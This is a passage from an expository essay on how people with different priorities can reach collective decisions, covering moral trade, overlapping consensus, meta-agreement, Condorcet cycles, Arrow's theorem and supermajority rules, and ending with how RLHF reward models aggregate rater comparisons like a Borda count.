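It is quite possible that deliberation would bring people's weights closer together but leave them with different ideas of what safety or pleasure consists of. They would then agree more about how to spend the town's surplus, but still be unwilling to let one another decide the future of a galaxy.

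## Finding agreements between people with different priorities

People can reach agreements even if their priorities never converge, and some agreements are possible only because their priorities differ. Someone who cares little about an issue can give way on it to someone who cares a lot, and ask for something in return.

### Trading across issues

For example, a town council might have two parties, the Greens, who want a tram line and early closing for bars, and the Liberals, who want neither. The Greens give the tram a weight of 0.8 and the bars 0.2, and the Liberals do the reverse. A party scores 1 on an issue if it gets all it wants and 0 if it gets nothing. If they compromise on each issue separately, with a short tram line and closing at midnight, each party scores 0.5 on both issues, for a weighted total of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the Greens get the whole tram line and the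 Liberals get unrestricted opening hours, each party's total is 0.8.

The gain comes entirely from the difference in weights. Let w_G and w_L be the weights that the Greens and the Liberals give to the tram. After the swap, the Greens have w_G and the Liberals have 1 − w_L, so

total = 1 + (w_G − w_L)

If the two weights are equal, the total is 1 however the parties divide the issues, and whatever one gains the other loses.

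A trade can work even when both parties rank the issues in the same order. Suppose both put the tram first, but the Greens give it a weight of 0.9 and the Liberals 0.6. If the Liberals win on the bars and the Greens get 70% of what they want on the tram, the Greens score 0.63 and the Liberals 0.58, both better than 0.5. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) describes a real exchange of this kind. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc interprets this as a trade between two sides that shared a value but held it at different intensities.

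Such trades require the issues to be separable, so that what a party gains on one does not depend on the other. If keeping bars open until four would fill the trams with drunks and halve the line's value to the Greens, the swap gives them only 0.4, and they should prefer the two compromises. Pelc adds that polarisation leaves parties with less to trade, because once people's views on every subject line up with their party, it is harder to find an issue that one side cares about and the other doesn't.

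Promises must also be credible. If the council votes on the tram tonight and on the bars next month, the Greens can get their tram line and then insist on midnight closing after all. They would end up with 0.9 and the Liberals with 0.4. The Liberals can foresee this, so they may refuse to give way on the tram. Putting both issues in a single motion removes the problem.

Finally, the parties must state their priorities honestly, and each has a reason not to. A mediator might divide the issues so that both parties get equal totals, based on the weights they report. If the Greens falsely claim to care equally about both issues, the mediator will give them the tram and 23% of what they want on the bars. Their true total rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and the Liberals' falls to 0.62. If both parties claim to care equally about both issues, the mediator sees no difference in their priorities and may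 as well split everything evenly, which brings both totals back to 0.5.

### Trading moral commitments

The same logic can apply to people's moral views. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause that matters more to the other, and both think the world is better as a result.

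Moral trade can work even between direct opponents. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the donations would cancel out, both should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The trade can still work if each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. Each then sees the pair of donations as worth a net $500 to their own side, and should still accept the trade if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

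Sometimes people have no second issue to trade. Ord imagines two people who could spend Sunday afternoon on their separate moral projects or work together on one of them. Suppose each rates working alone at 5, working together on their own project at 12, and working together on the other's project at 4. Neither will agree to help the other outright, but both should agree to toss a coin to choose the project, because the toss is worth 8 on average, compared with 5 for working alone.

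Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping to his diet. Friends can take each other's word, and strangers can put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. She would find it harder to know whether he would have kept eating meat without the deal. Paul may not know this himself, and no contract can settle it. Such offers could also encourage people to eat meat so that someone will pay them to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making offers if they thought they did more harm than good, but then the benefits of trading would be lost too.

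A moral trade also doesn't have to look good to anyone except the people making it. If Ana and Ben agreed to divide the town's surplus between patrols and a refund, Chloe would get no home help. Ord expects trades to help outsiders more often than harm them, provided people of all views take part, but he has no data on this.

People have made moral trades through websites that matched voters in different states during the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. A Ralph Nader supporter in a closely fought state could agree to vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader still got one towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. Thousands of people posted offers, and a federal appeals court later held that such swaps were legal if they were honest and no money changed hands.

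Repledge, a site planned for the 2012 election, would have cancelled Democratic donations against Republican ones and sent the money to charity, but it never carried out a trade. Ord writes that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether the site was legal and presumes that this stopped it. Pelc writes that the commission eventually approved the site but the founder ran out of money.

Pelc tested whether Americans would accept a deal like Repledge's. In his first survey, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and that someone called Taylor had $100 for the opposite one. Instead, they could both give the money to a charity of the respondent's choice, such as a children's hospital. Half considered donations to political parties, and half considered donations to campaigns for or against abortion rights. Pelc also asked respondents for their main reservation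 about the deal.

| | Parties | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept the deal | 86% | 73% |
| Main reservation: Taylor may not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over moral or political beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side uses donations better | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Fear of betrayal was three times as common when the subject was abortion, as one would expect if more people treat their view of it as sacred. Respondents who first read that members of Congress trade votes were less willing to accept the deal, although Pelc had expected this information to make it seem normal.

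His second survey covered 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 campaign. About 83% accepted the deal, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones. Pelc had expected strong partisans to be less willing, because they give up more by not donating to their party. But his formula doesn't imply this. It adds up the good a person thinks their donation does for their party, the harm done by the opponent's donation, and the good done by donating to public parks. If both people donate to their parties, the first two terms cancel, however strongly the person feels. If both give to the parks, only the third term remains, so the deal is better for everyone. Stronger feelings do increase the temptation to donate to one's own party while the other side gives to the parks. Strong partisans may therefore have refused more often because they distrusted their opponents,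 or because they thought their own side would use the money better.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and giving away an imaginary $100 costs nothing. People who donate to campaigns may also be less flexible than people who answer surveys.

### Agreeing for different reasons

People can also agree without trading anything if one option suits them all. The town might use its surplus for a night bus. Ana likes it because nobody has to walk home in the dark, Ben because people without cars can go out when they please, and Chloe because care workers can reach their patients. If the bus scores 0.7 on safety, on freedom and on care, all three residents rate it at 0.7, because each person's weights add up to 1. That is higher than the 0.6 each gives their favourite among the other policies. An option that does fairly well on everything can win over people with very different priorities without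 any discussion of whose priorities are right.

John Rawls hoped that whole societies could agree in this way on their basic principles. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that citizens with different religions and philosophies can support the same conception of justice, each for their own moral reasons. His main example is religious toleration. After the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other because neither could win. Rawls called this a *modus vivendi*, which lasts only as long as the balance of power. An overlapping consensus would survive one group becoming the majority, because each group supports toleration on moral grounds. A believer might support it because she thinks God wants faith to be free, and a secular liberal because she values autonomy.

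Critics object that Rawls seeks agreement only among "reasonable" citizens, so he gets it partly by definition. The problem is clearest when shared principles conflict and someone has to rank them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls discussed abortion in terms of respect for human life, the equality of women, and society's need to reproduce itself over time. He wrote that any reasonable balance of these values would give women a right to abortion in the first three months. Many opponents of abortion accept all three values but weigh them differently, which would make them unreasonable by his standard. Rawls later said he had been stating an opinion, not making an argument.

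In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people can agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. For example, people may agree to protect endangered species even though some believe they have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. He thought judges should often decide cases without settling the deeper theory, so that people can live together without anyone having to lose an argument about fundamentals.

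Ronald Dworkin replied in *In Praise of Theory* (1997) that judges cannot tell in advance how much theory a case will require, since a challenge to a settled rule may force them to justify it from deeper principles. The same problem would arise with the night bus if the town had to cut its service by half. Ben would keep the buses that run after the bars close, and Chloe would keep those that take carers to work at five in the morning. Their agreement would have given them a bus until then, but it wouldn't help them choose which buses to keep, because they wanted the service for different reasons.

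### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

If no option suits everyone, discussion may still help people agree on what they disagree about, which Christian List calls meta-agreement. Meta-agreement can prevent a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ana, Ben and Chloe's original preferences among patrols, the refund and home help form such a cycle.

A cycle cannot occur if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. The three residents' preferences don't fit any such line. The middle of three options would be nobody's last choice, but each of the town's policies is somebody's last choice.

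Suppose they talk it over and learn that many elderly people would spend their refund on home help. The refund's score on care rises from 0 to 0.4, which raises Chloe's rating of it from 0.10 to 0.34, just above the 0.30 she gives to patrols. All three can now place the policies on a line by how much money reaches people who need care, with patrols at one end, the refund in the middle and home help at the other. The refund beats each of the other policies by two votes to one. The residents' weights and first choices haven't changed, so they still disagree about what is best.

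*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in Deliberative Polls. In these polls, researchers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in randomly assigned small groups and questioning competing experts and policymakers, after which the researchers interview them again.

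To measure the change, List and colleagues calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one line. Among the three residents, this share rises from two-thirds to 1. With three options and no ties, it is always at least two-thirds, but it can fall to one-third with four options and 2/15 with five. A share below 1 can still be useful. When List and colleagues generated a million random sets of rankings of three options, the higher the share, the more likely one option was to beat all the others.

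Participants' rankings came closer to fitting a single line after deliberation. This shift was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so growing agreement cannot explain the shift.

However, comparing answers before and after the weekend cannot by itself show that discussion caused the change, and people who learn more may differ from the others in other ways. List and colleagues also note that people can end up on the same line by copying politicians they identify with, which takes much less thought. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examines the claims that small-group discussion makes people's attitudes more uniform, pushes them towards extremes, or lets some participants dominate.

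Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement requires much more than it seems to and leaves little room for pluralism. In one of their examples, people must choose whether to ban religious schools, allow private ones, or fund them publicly. One can arrange these options on a line by how available they make religious education. But someone who cares most about equality might prefer a ban or public funding to private schools that only the rich can afford. Her ranking does not fit the line, because she likes the middle option least. To fit, she would have to stop judging the options by equality or give it less weight, and asking her to do so comes close to asking her to change her priorities. The objection shows that deliberation should not aim to get everyone onto one line. It weakens List and colleagues' finding less, because most people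 can fit the line while she keeps her ranking.

### An AI mediator

A weekend with moderators and experts is expensive, so researchers have tried to get some of the benefit from a language model. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one such system. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and the system drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the most predicted support. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

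More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. The revised statements gave weight to what dissenters had said, not just to the majority view. But 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals.

A system that looks for statements everyone will endorse may also favour vague ones. Ana, Ben and Chloe would all sign a statement that the surplus should make the town safer, freer and kinder, but they would still not know how to spend the money. A harder test would be to give groups a real budget and see whether those that used the mediator reached a decision more often, and whether their members still supported it when it was time to pay.

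### Telling people that they share values

People often think others' values are further from their own than they are, and correcting this mistake might make them less hostile. Hanel and Wolf's experiment with graphs of Leavers and Remainers gives some support to this. In 2017, they asked 206 people how easily the two sides could get along, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw overlapping curves answered 56 on average, and those who saw bar charts of the average differences answered 45, a gap of 0.51 standard deviations.

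The effect on people's own feelings was much weaker. Participants rated those who had voted the other way at 46 after seeing the curves and at 41 after seeing the bars, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations that could easily be chance. Their willingness to talk to someone from the other side did not differ significantly. A study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.20 more often than not, so a small benefit remains possible. But every group saw graphs, so the bar charts may have made relations look worse rather than the curves making them look better. Participants answered right after seeing the graphs, and Hanel and Wolf did not contact them again, so the effect may not have outlasted the survey.

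A message about shared values can make people feel more hopeful without changing how they see their opponents. Harré, Madden and colleagues, in *Sharing Values as a Foundation for Collective Hope*, asked 1,085 New Zealanders, mostly from left-leaning groups, what they valued for its own sake. They then showed a display of the answers, such as nature and friendship, to 121 others, who mostly wrote that they felt reassured, hopeful and part of a human community. Because the answers came largely from one side, people could learn little from the display about what the other side values.

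In his second survey, Pelc asked half of the respondents about the other party before they considered the trade, and the other half after telling them that their opponent had agreed to it. Those who had completed the imaginary trade were slightly more tolerant, but the difference was not statistically significant. Making a real deal with an opponent might increase tolerance more than reading about one. Pelc's conference abstract is more optimistic. *Moral Trade Under Polarization* suggests that moral trade may itself reduce polarisation.

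Another approach is to have people argue the other side's case. Hurst and Hurst (2026), in *Moral perspective-taking can reduce polarization around climate policy in the United States*, combined this with moral framing in four online experiments on fossil fuels and fracking, and found that the combination made participants' views more moderate. However, people can become more moderate on fracking without thinking any better of those who disagree with them.

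## Choosing one policy when no agreement is found

Ana, Ben and Chloe may fail to find a trade, and the night bus may cost more than the town has. If they must spend the surplus by the end of the year or lose it, they need a rule for choosing a policy that some of them will dislike. Majority voting, the obvious rule, gives no answer with their priorities.

### Majorities that go in a circle

The three residents can vote on the policies two at a time, with each of them choosing the policy they rate higher.

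| Vote | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety against freedom | Safety | Freedom | Safety | Safety, 2–1 |
| Freedom against care | Freedom | Freedom | Care | Freedom, 2–1 |
| Care against safety | Safety | Care | Care | Care, 2–1 |

The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in 1785. The majority has no consistent ranking, even though each resident does. If the town votes between two policies and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the result.

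A compromise can break the cycle. Suppose a fourth policy delivers a share m of each of the three goods. Like the night bus, it gets the same rating from everyone, which here is m. The residents rate each single-purpose policy 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in some order. If m is above 0.6, all three prefer the compromise. If m is between 0.3 and 0.6, the compromise beats each single-purpose policy by two to one, opposed only by the resident who likes that policy best, so it can win while delivering less than a third of each good. If m is below 0.3, it loses to every single-purpose policy.

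A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in pairwise votes. A ballot that records only first choices can fail to identify it. If m is 0.5, for example, the compromise is everyone's second choice, so it gets no votes.

### What Arrow proved

Other rules use more of each ranking. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving points for each place, such as three for first, two for second and one for last. Without the compromise, each of the town's policies gets six points, so Borda's rule produces a three-way tie instead of a cycle.

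Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, stopped testing rules one at a time and asked whether any rule could meet a short list of conditions. His rules turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. In plain words, the conditions are:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
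4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. There is nobody whose preferences the group always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second, and Borda's rule fails the fourth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates Borda's failure with four candidates and three voters. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Borda's rule gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third, and one for last, so B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 and A wins, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

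Weakening the second condition doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard examined rules under which the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. He found that any such rule meeting the other conditions gives a veto to everyone in some set of members. If all three residents have a veto, every pair of the town's policies is tied.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that must handle every possible set of rankings and may use nothing except rankings. A town may know that some rankings will not occur, or may be able to find out how much people care. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent.

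### Preferences that cannot produce a cycle

Suppose the town has to decide only what share of the surplus to spend on safety. Ana wants 60%, Chloe 30% and Ben 10%, and each likes a share less the further it is from their own. Chloe's 30% beats any higher share because she and Ben vote for it, and any lower share because she and Ana do. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences like these, majority voting produces a consistent ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top. With an even number of voters, ties can make the ranking inconsistent, but adding one fixed ballot that is also single-peaked prevents this.

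In 1966, Amartya Sen found a weaker condition called value restriction (the name has nothing to do with moral values). It requires that any three options include one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because nobody ranks the middle option last. So do preferences where people either love or hate one of the options, because nobody ranks it second. The town's policies don't meet it, since each is one resident's first choice, another's second and another's last.

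Cycles are also impossible if people's weights differ along only one line. Suppose everyone gives care a weight of 0.2, and people differ only in how they divide the other 0.8 between safety and freedom. If w is a person's weight for safety, then for any two policies x and y

U(x) − U(y) = w × S + (0.8 − w) × F + 0.2 × C

where S, F and C are the amounts by which x beats y on safety, freedom and care. As w rises, this difference changes sign at most once. So if the person with the median w prefers x, everyone on at least one side of her does too, and together they are a majority. The majority therefore always agrees with her ranking, which is consistent. An effective dimension of one rules out cycles however many goods are at stake, but the four to eight estimated for Schwartz's values gives no such guarantee.

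### When policies vary in more than one way

If the residents can propose any division of the money among the three goods, policies vary in two dimensions, since the third share is whatever remains. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out the conditions a policy in such a space must meet to be unbeatable by majority vote. He assumed that preferences change smoothly as the policy changes. With an odd number of voters who all have different ideal policies, an unbeatable policy must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters must form pairs who want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions.

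Suppose each resident prefers divisions closer to their own weights. If Ben's ideal were 45% for safety, 20% for freedom and 35% for care, it would lie exactly halfway between Ana's 60/30/10 and Chloe's 30/10/60. No other division could beat it, because Ben would oppose any change and no change could please both Ana and Chloe. But if his ideal moved slightly off the line between theirs, some other division would beat it. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, consider such exact symmetry highly unlikely in a large national election.

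Without that symmetry, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, as McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. The series can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative. The proof assumes only that each person's preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions.

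The town can reach such a policy in three votes. The table assumes that value grows in proportion to spending and that a proposal may waste some of the money.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Chloe | In favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third for each good (the start) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 20% safety, 80% freedom | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Ana, Ben |
| 70% safety, 10% care, 20% wasted | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.27 | Ana, Chloe |
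| 10% freedom, 50% care, 40% wasted | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.31 | Ben, Chloe |

Everyone votes honestly, and a majority approves each step, but all three residents end up worse off than at the start. A chair who wanted this result could get it by choosing the proposals and closing the meeting after the third vote. The residents can defend themselves by looking ahead, or by insisting on one more vote, in which all three would vote to return to equal shares. McKelvey's theorem proves that such a path exists, but voters will follow it to the end only if the chair is powerful or they are short-sighted.

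### Requiring a larger majority

A town can make its decisions more stable by requiring more than a bare majority to replace a policy. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how large that majority must be to guarantee that at least one policy is safe from replacement. When policies vary along d dimensions, it must be more than d/(d + 1) of the voters. This result assumes that the possible policies form a bounded region that includes its edges and every mixture of any two policies in it. It also assumes that people's preferences are continuous and convex, where convex means roughly that nobody likes a mixture of two policies less than both of them. For a list of T separate options, the majority must be more than (T − 1)/T, so with the town's three policies all three residents would have to agree.

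Greenberg's majority is the smallest that works for every possible set of such preferences. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a much smaller one is enough if people's attitudes are sufficiently similar. They restricted both individual preferences and how those preferences are distributed across the population. In the simplest case, people prefer policies closer to their own ideal, and the density of ideal points is concave, which rules out separate camps with a gap between them. Under a 64% rule, no alternative can then defeat the mean voter's favorite policy, however many dimensions there are. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) extended the result to a much wider class of distributions, including the bell curve.

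The reason is geometric. Everyone who prefers a rival policy to the mean voter's favourite lies beyond a flat boundary halfway between the two. If ideal points fill a convex region evenly, the share of people beyond any such boundary is at most

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

which rises towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, as dimensions are added. The table compares this with Greenberg's threshold.

| Dimensions | Greenberg: required majority must exceed | Evenly spread ideals: largest possible majority against the mean |
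|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 10 | 91% | 61% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 63% |

If voters fall into separate camps, pairwise votes can again fail to produce an overall winner. In a town of 3,000 with equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Chloe, any two camps make up two thirds of the voters. Safety still beats freedom, freedom beats care and care beats safety, each with more than 64% of the vote. Groups overlap heavily on most values, so one broad cloud of people is more plausible than separate camps, but opinion on a particular issue may still split into camps.

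Requiring a large majority also protects bad policies. Under a 64% rule, a policy stays in place even if 60% of people want to replace it with the same alternative. Under Greenberg's threshold for ten dimensions, about a tenth of voters can block any change.

### How often cycles occur

Three options can be strictly ranked in six ways, so three people can hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. Twelve of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance of a cycle rises to about 9% in a large electorate, and with ten options there is no Condorcet winner about half the time. But people's rankings are not random, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely.

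Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in 253 national elections in 59 countries, using surveys in which 424,413 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and worked out who would have won each pairwise vote. No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle did prevent one in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

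Other researchers have found a few likely cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll on whom Danes wanted as prime minister. Barbaro and Kurella's review of earlier research lists the 2016 American presidential election as another, which they could not test with their own data because most American surveys asked about only two candidates. They also cite Desai and Kalandrakis (2025), who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that in most of them no party strictly beat all the others, although every election had at least one party that no other party beat.

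Records of actual ballots show a similar pattern in public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and in 1,056 of 1,070 local council elections in Scotland. The share was only 73.6% among 22,309 polls on a free voting website. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also includes sets of rankings from outside politics, such as Formula 1 seasons, finds an outright Condorcet winner in 86% of cases overall, but in only 37% of those that rank cities. Some of the rest are ties rather than cycles. In another 28% of the city rankings, at least one city was unbeaten but tied with another.

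Barbaro and Kurella suggest that cycles are rare in national elections because voters see the parties in terms of a few lines of conflict, or even one. This fits the calculation for weights that differ along one line. But elections offer only a few options, which parties have put together, while McKelvey's theorem covers every policy that anyone could propose. Three people dividing a budget are much closer to McKelvey's case, so the rarity of cycles in national elections is weak evidence that they will avoid one.

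### Counting how much people care

Majority voting counts mild and strong preferences equally. When safety beats freedom in the town, Ben loses 0.5, while Ana gains 0.3 and Chloe gains 0.2. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, in a choice between two options, giving each person votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose produces the highest total utility. With votes weighted this way, safety and freedom tie at 0.5 each. The other two votes also tie, so the cycle disappears.

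Ratings also allow the town to judge the compromise in other ways. How good it must be to win depends on the rule.

| Rule | The compromise wins if m is above |
|---|---|
| Choose the policy whose least satisfied resident is best off | 0.10 |
| Majority votes between pairs | 0.30 |
| Choose the highest total rating | 0.33 |
| Require everyone to prefer it | 0.60 |

The first and third rules require comparisons between people. To add up ratings, the town has to know whether Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss. To help the least satisfied resident, it has to know who that is. The town can't learn either from the weights, because they add up to 1 for everyone only by convention.

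Suppose Ana feels everything twice as strongly as the others. Doubling her ratings raises the totals to 1.6 for safety, 1.3 for freedom and 1.1 for care, so safety wins instead of tying. But Ana would still make the same choices and accept the same trades, so her answers to trade-off questions would not reveal the difference. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so he allowed only rankings. Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not avoid Arrow's result unless the measurements are comparable between people. Anyone who averages people's ratings, including a developer training an AI system, has to assume how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's.

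Using grades such as "good" and "poor" requires a weaker assumption, that people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed ranking options by their median grade, and a rule of this kind can meet Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow accepted that his framework had left this possibility out. But if people's standards for each grade differ widely, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

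When strong feelings count for more, people have a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose the compromise delivers 0.4 of each good and the town chooses the policy with the highest total rating. With honest ratings, the compromise wins by 1.2 to 1.0. If Ana instead rates the safety policy 1 and every other policy 0, safety wins by 1.4 to 0.8, and her true rating of the result rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If all three residents do the same for their own favorites, the single-purpose policies tie and the compromise gets 0. Drawing lots among the three then gives each resident an average true rating of 0.33, less than the 0.4 each would get if all rated honestly.

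People can sometimes manipulate rules that use only rankings, too. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule accepts any rankings, always picks a single winner and can pick any of three or more options, then either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. To gain reliably this way, people need to know a good deal about how others will vote, which is easier among three neighbours than among millions of strangers.

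Single-peaked preferences again allow an exception. When the town votes only on the share for safety, Ana gains nothing by asking for 100% instead of 60%, because the median stays at Chloe's 30%. If the town used the average, Ana's exaggeration would raise the share from 33% to 47%. Exaggerating doesn't change the median because it doesn't depend on how far above 30% Ana's request is. For the same reason, she can't use her vote to show that she cares more than the others do.

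## Building and testing an AI system for people with different priorities

Developers who train a chatbot on people's judgements combine those judgements by some rule, often without having chosen one, whereas a town can choose its voting rule openly.

### Pooling everyone's comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers pool all the comparisons, leave out who made them, and fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. The gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other:

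P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the raters, and the question is what the town should do with its surplus. Their majority votes form a cycle with equal margins, so the reward model that best fits their comparisons gives all three policies the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although a majority prefers one policy in each pair. More comparisons from the same three people would not change this. Averaging the weights they give to safety, freedom and care also produces a tie, because each value averages one third, even though each resident has a clear view on the policies. Developers usually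 also penalise a chatbot for straying far from its earlier behaviour, so this one would keep recommending whichever policy it tended to recommend before the training.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted in this way ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. When the model fits the data as well as possible, the number of wins it predicts for each answer equals that answer's actual number of wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

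The consequences are easier to see in a town with three people like Ana and two like Ben.

| Policy | Against patrols | Against the refund | Against home help | Borda count | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Refund | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.42 |
| Home help | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0.18 |

Patrols win most comparisons with each of the other two policies, but the refund gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that the refund wins 58% of its comparisons with patrols, but it actually wins 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda's rule. It is not obviously a failure here, because the refund also has a higher average rating than patrols.

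A developer should worry more that the result depends on home help, which nobody ranks first. If raters never saw it, patrols would win with 60%. This is how Borda's rule breaks Arrow's fourth condition, and in training the developer decides which answers raters see. Raters can exploit the rule too. If the three people like Ana claim to prefer home help to the refund, the refund's Borda count falls to 40%, home help rises to 50%, and patrols win with 60%.

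Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In the original town, a compromise that delivered 0.31 of each good would win the same comparisons as one that delivered 0.59. Pooled training would rank either one first, even though the weaker one's average rating of 0.31 is below the single-purpose policies' 0.33. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of utility from reading about it, and the other 20% each gain 20. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 points on average, but 80% of raters vote against it.

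Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by average welfare from such comparisons alone, however many it has. Pooling people's comparisons does give the correct ranking if the differences between people act like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every answer. Differences in priorities may not meet that condition, because a person who gives more weight to safety has less weight to give to something else.

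*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures an alignment method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained system delivers, in the worst case. Distortion depends on β, which describes how reliably people pick the answer they rate higher. When β is large, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is about β/2, so if β is 10, the system might deliver only about a fifth of the achievable average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for answers that hold up in comparisons against any rival, achieves this guarantee. RLHF does worse, and exponentially worse once developers limit how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. If they do not draw the pairs of answers for people to compare independently from one fixed distribution, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

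More reliable raters make the guarantee weaker because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer an answer. Someone with only a slight preference will sometimes pick the other answer by mistake, so the rate of mistakes indicates how strong the preference is. Perfectly consistent raters provide no such information. These results describe worst cases and don't measure how much welfare an ordinary chatbot loses.

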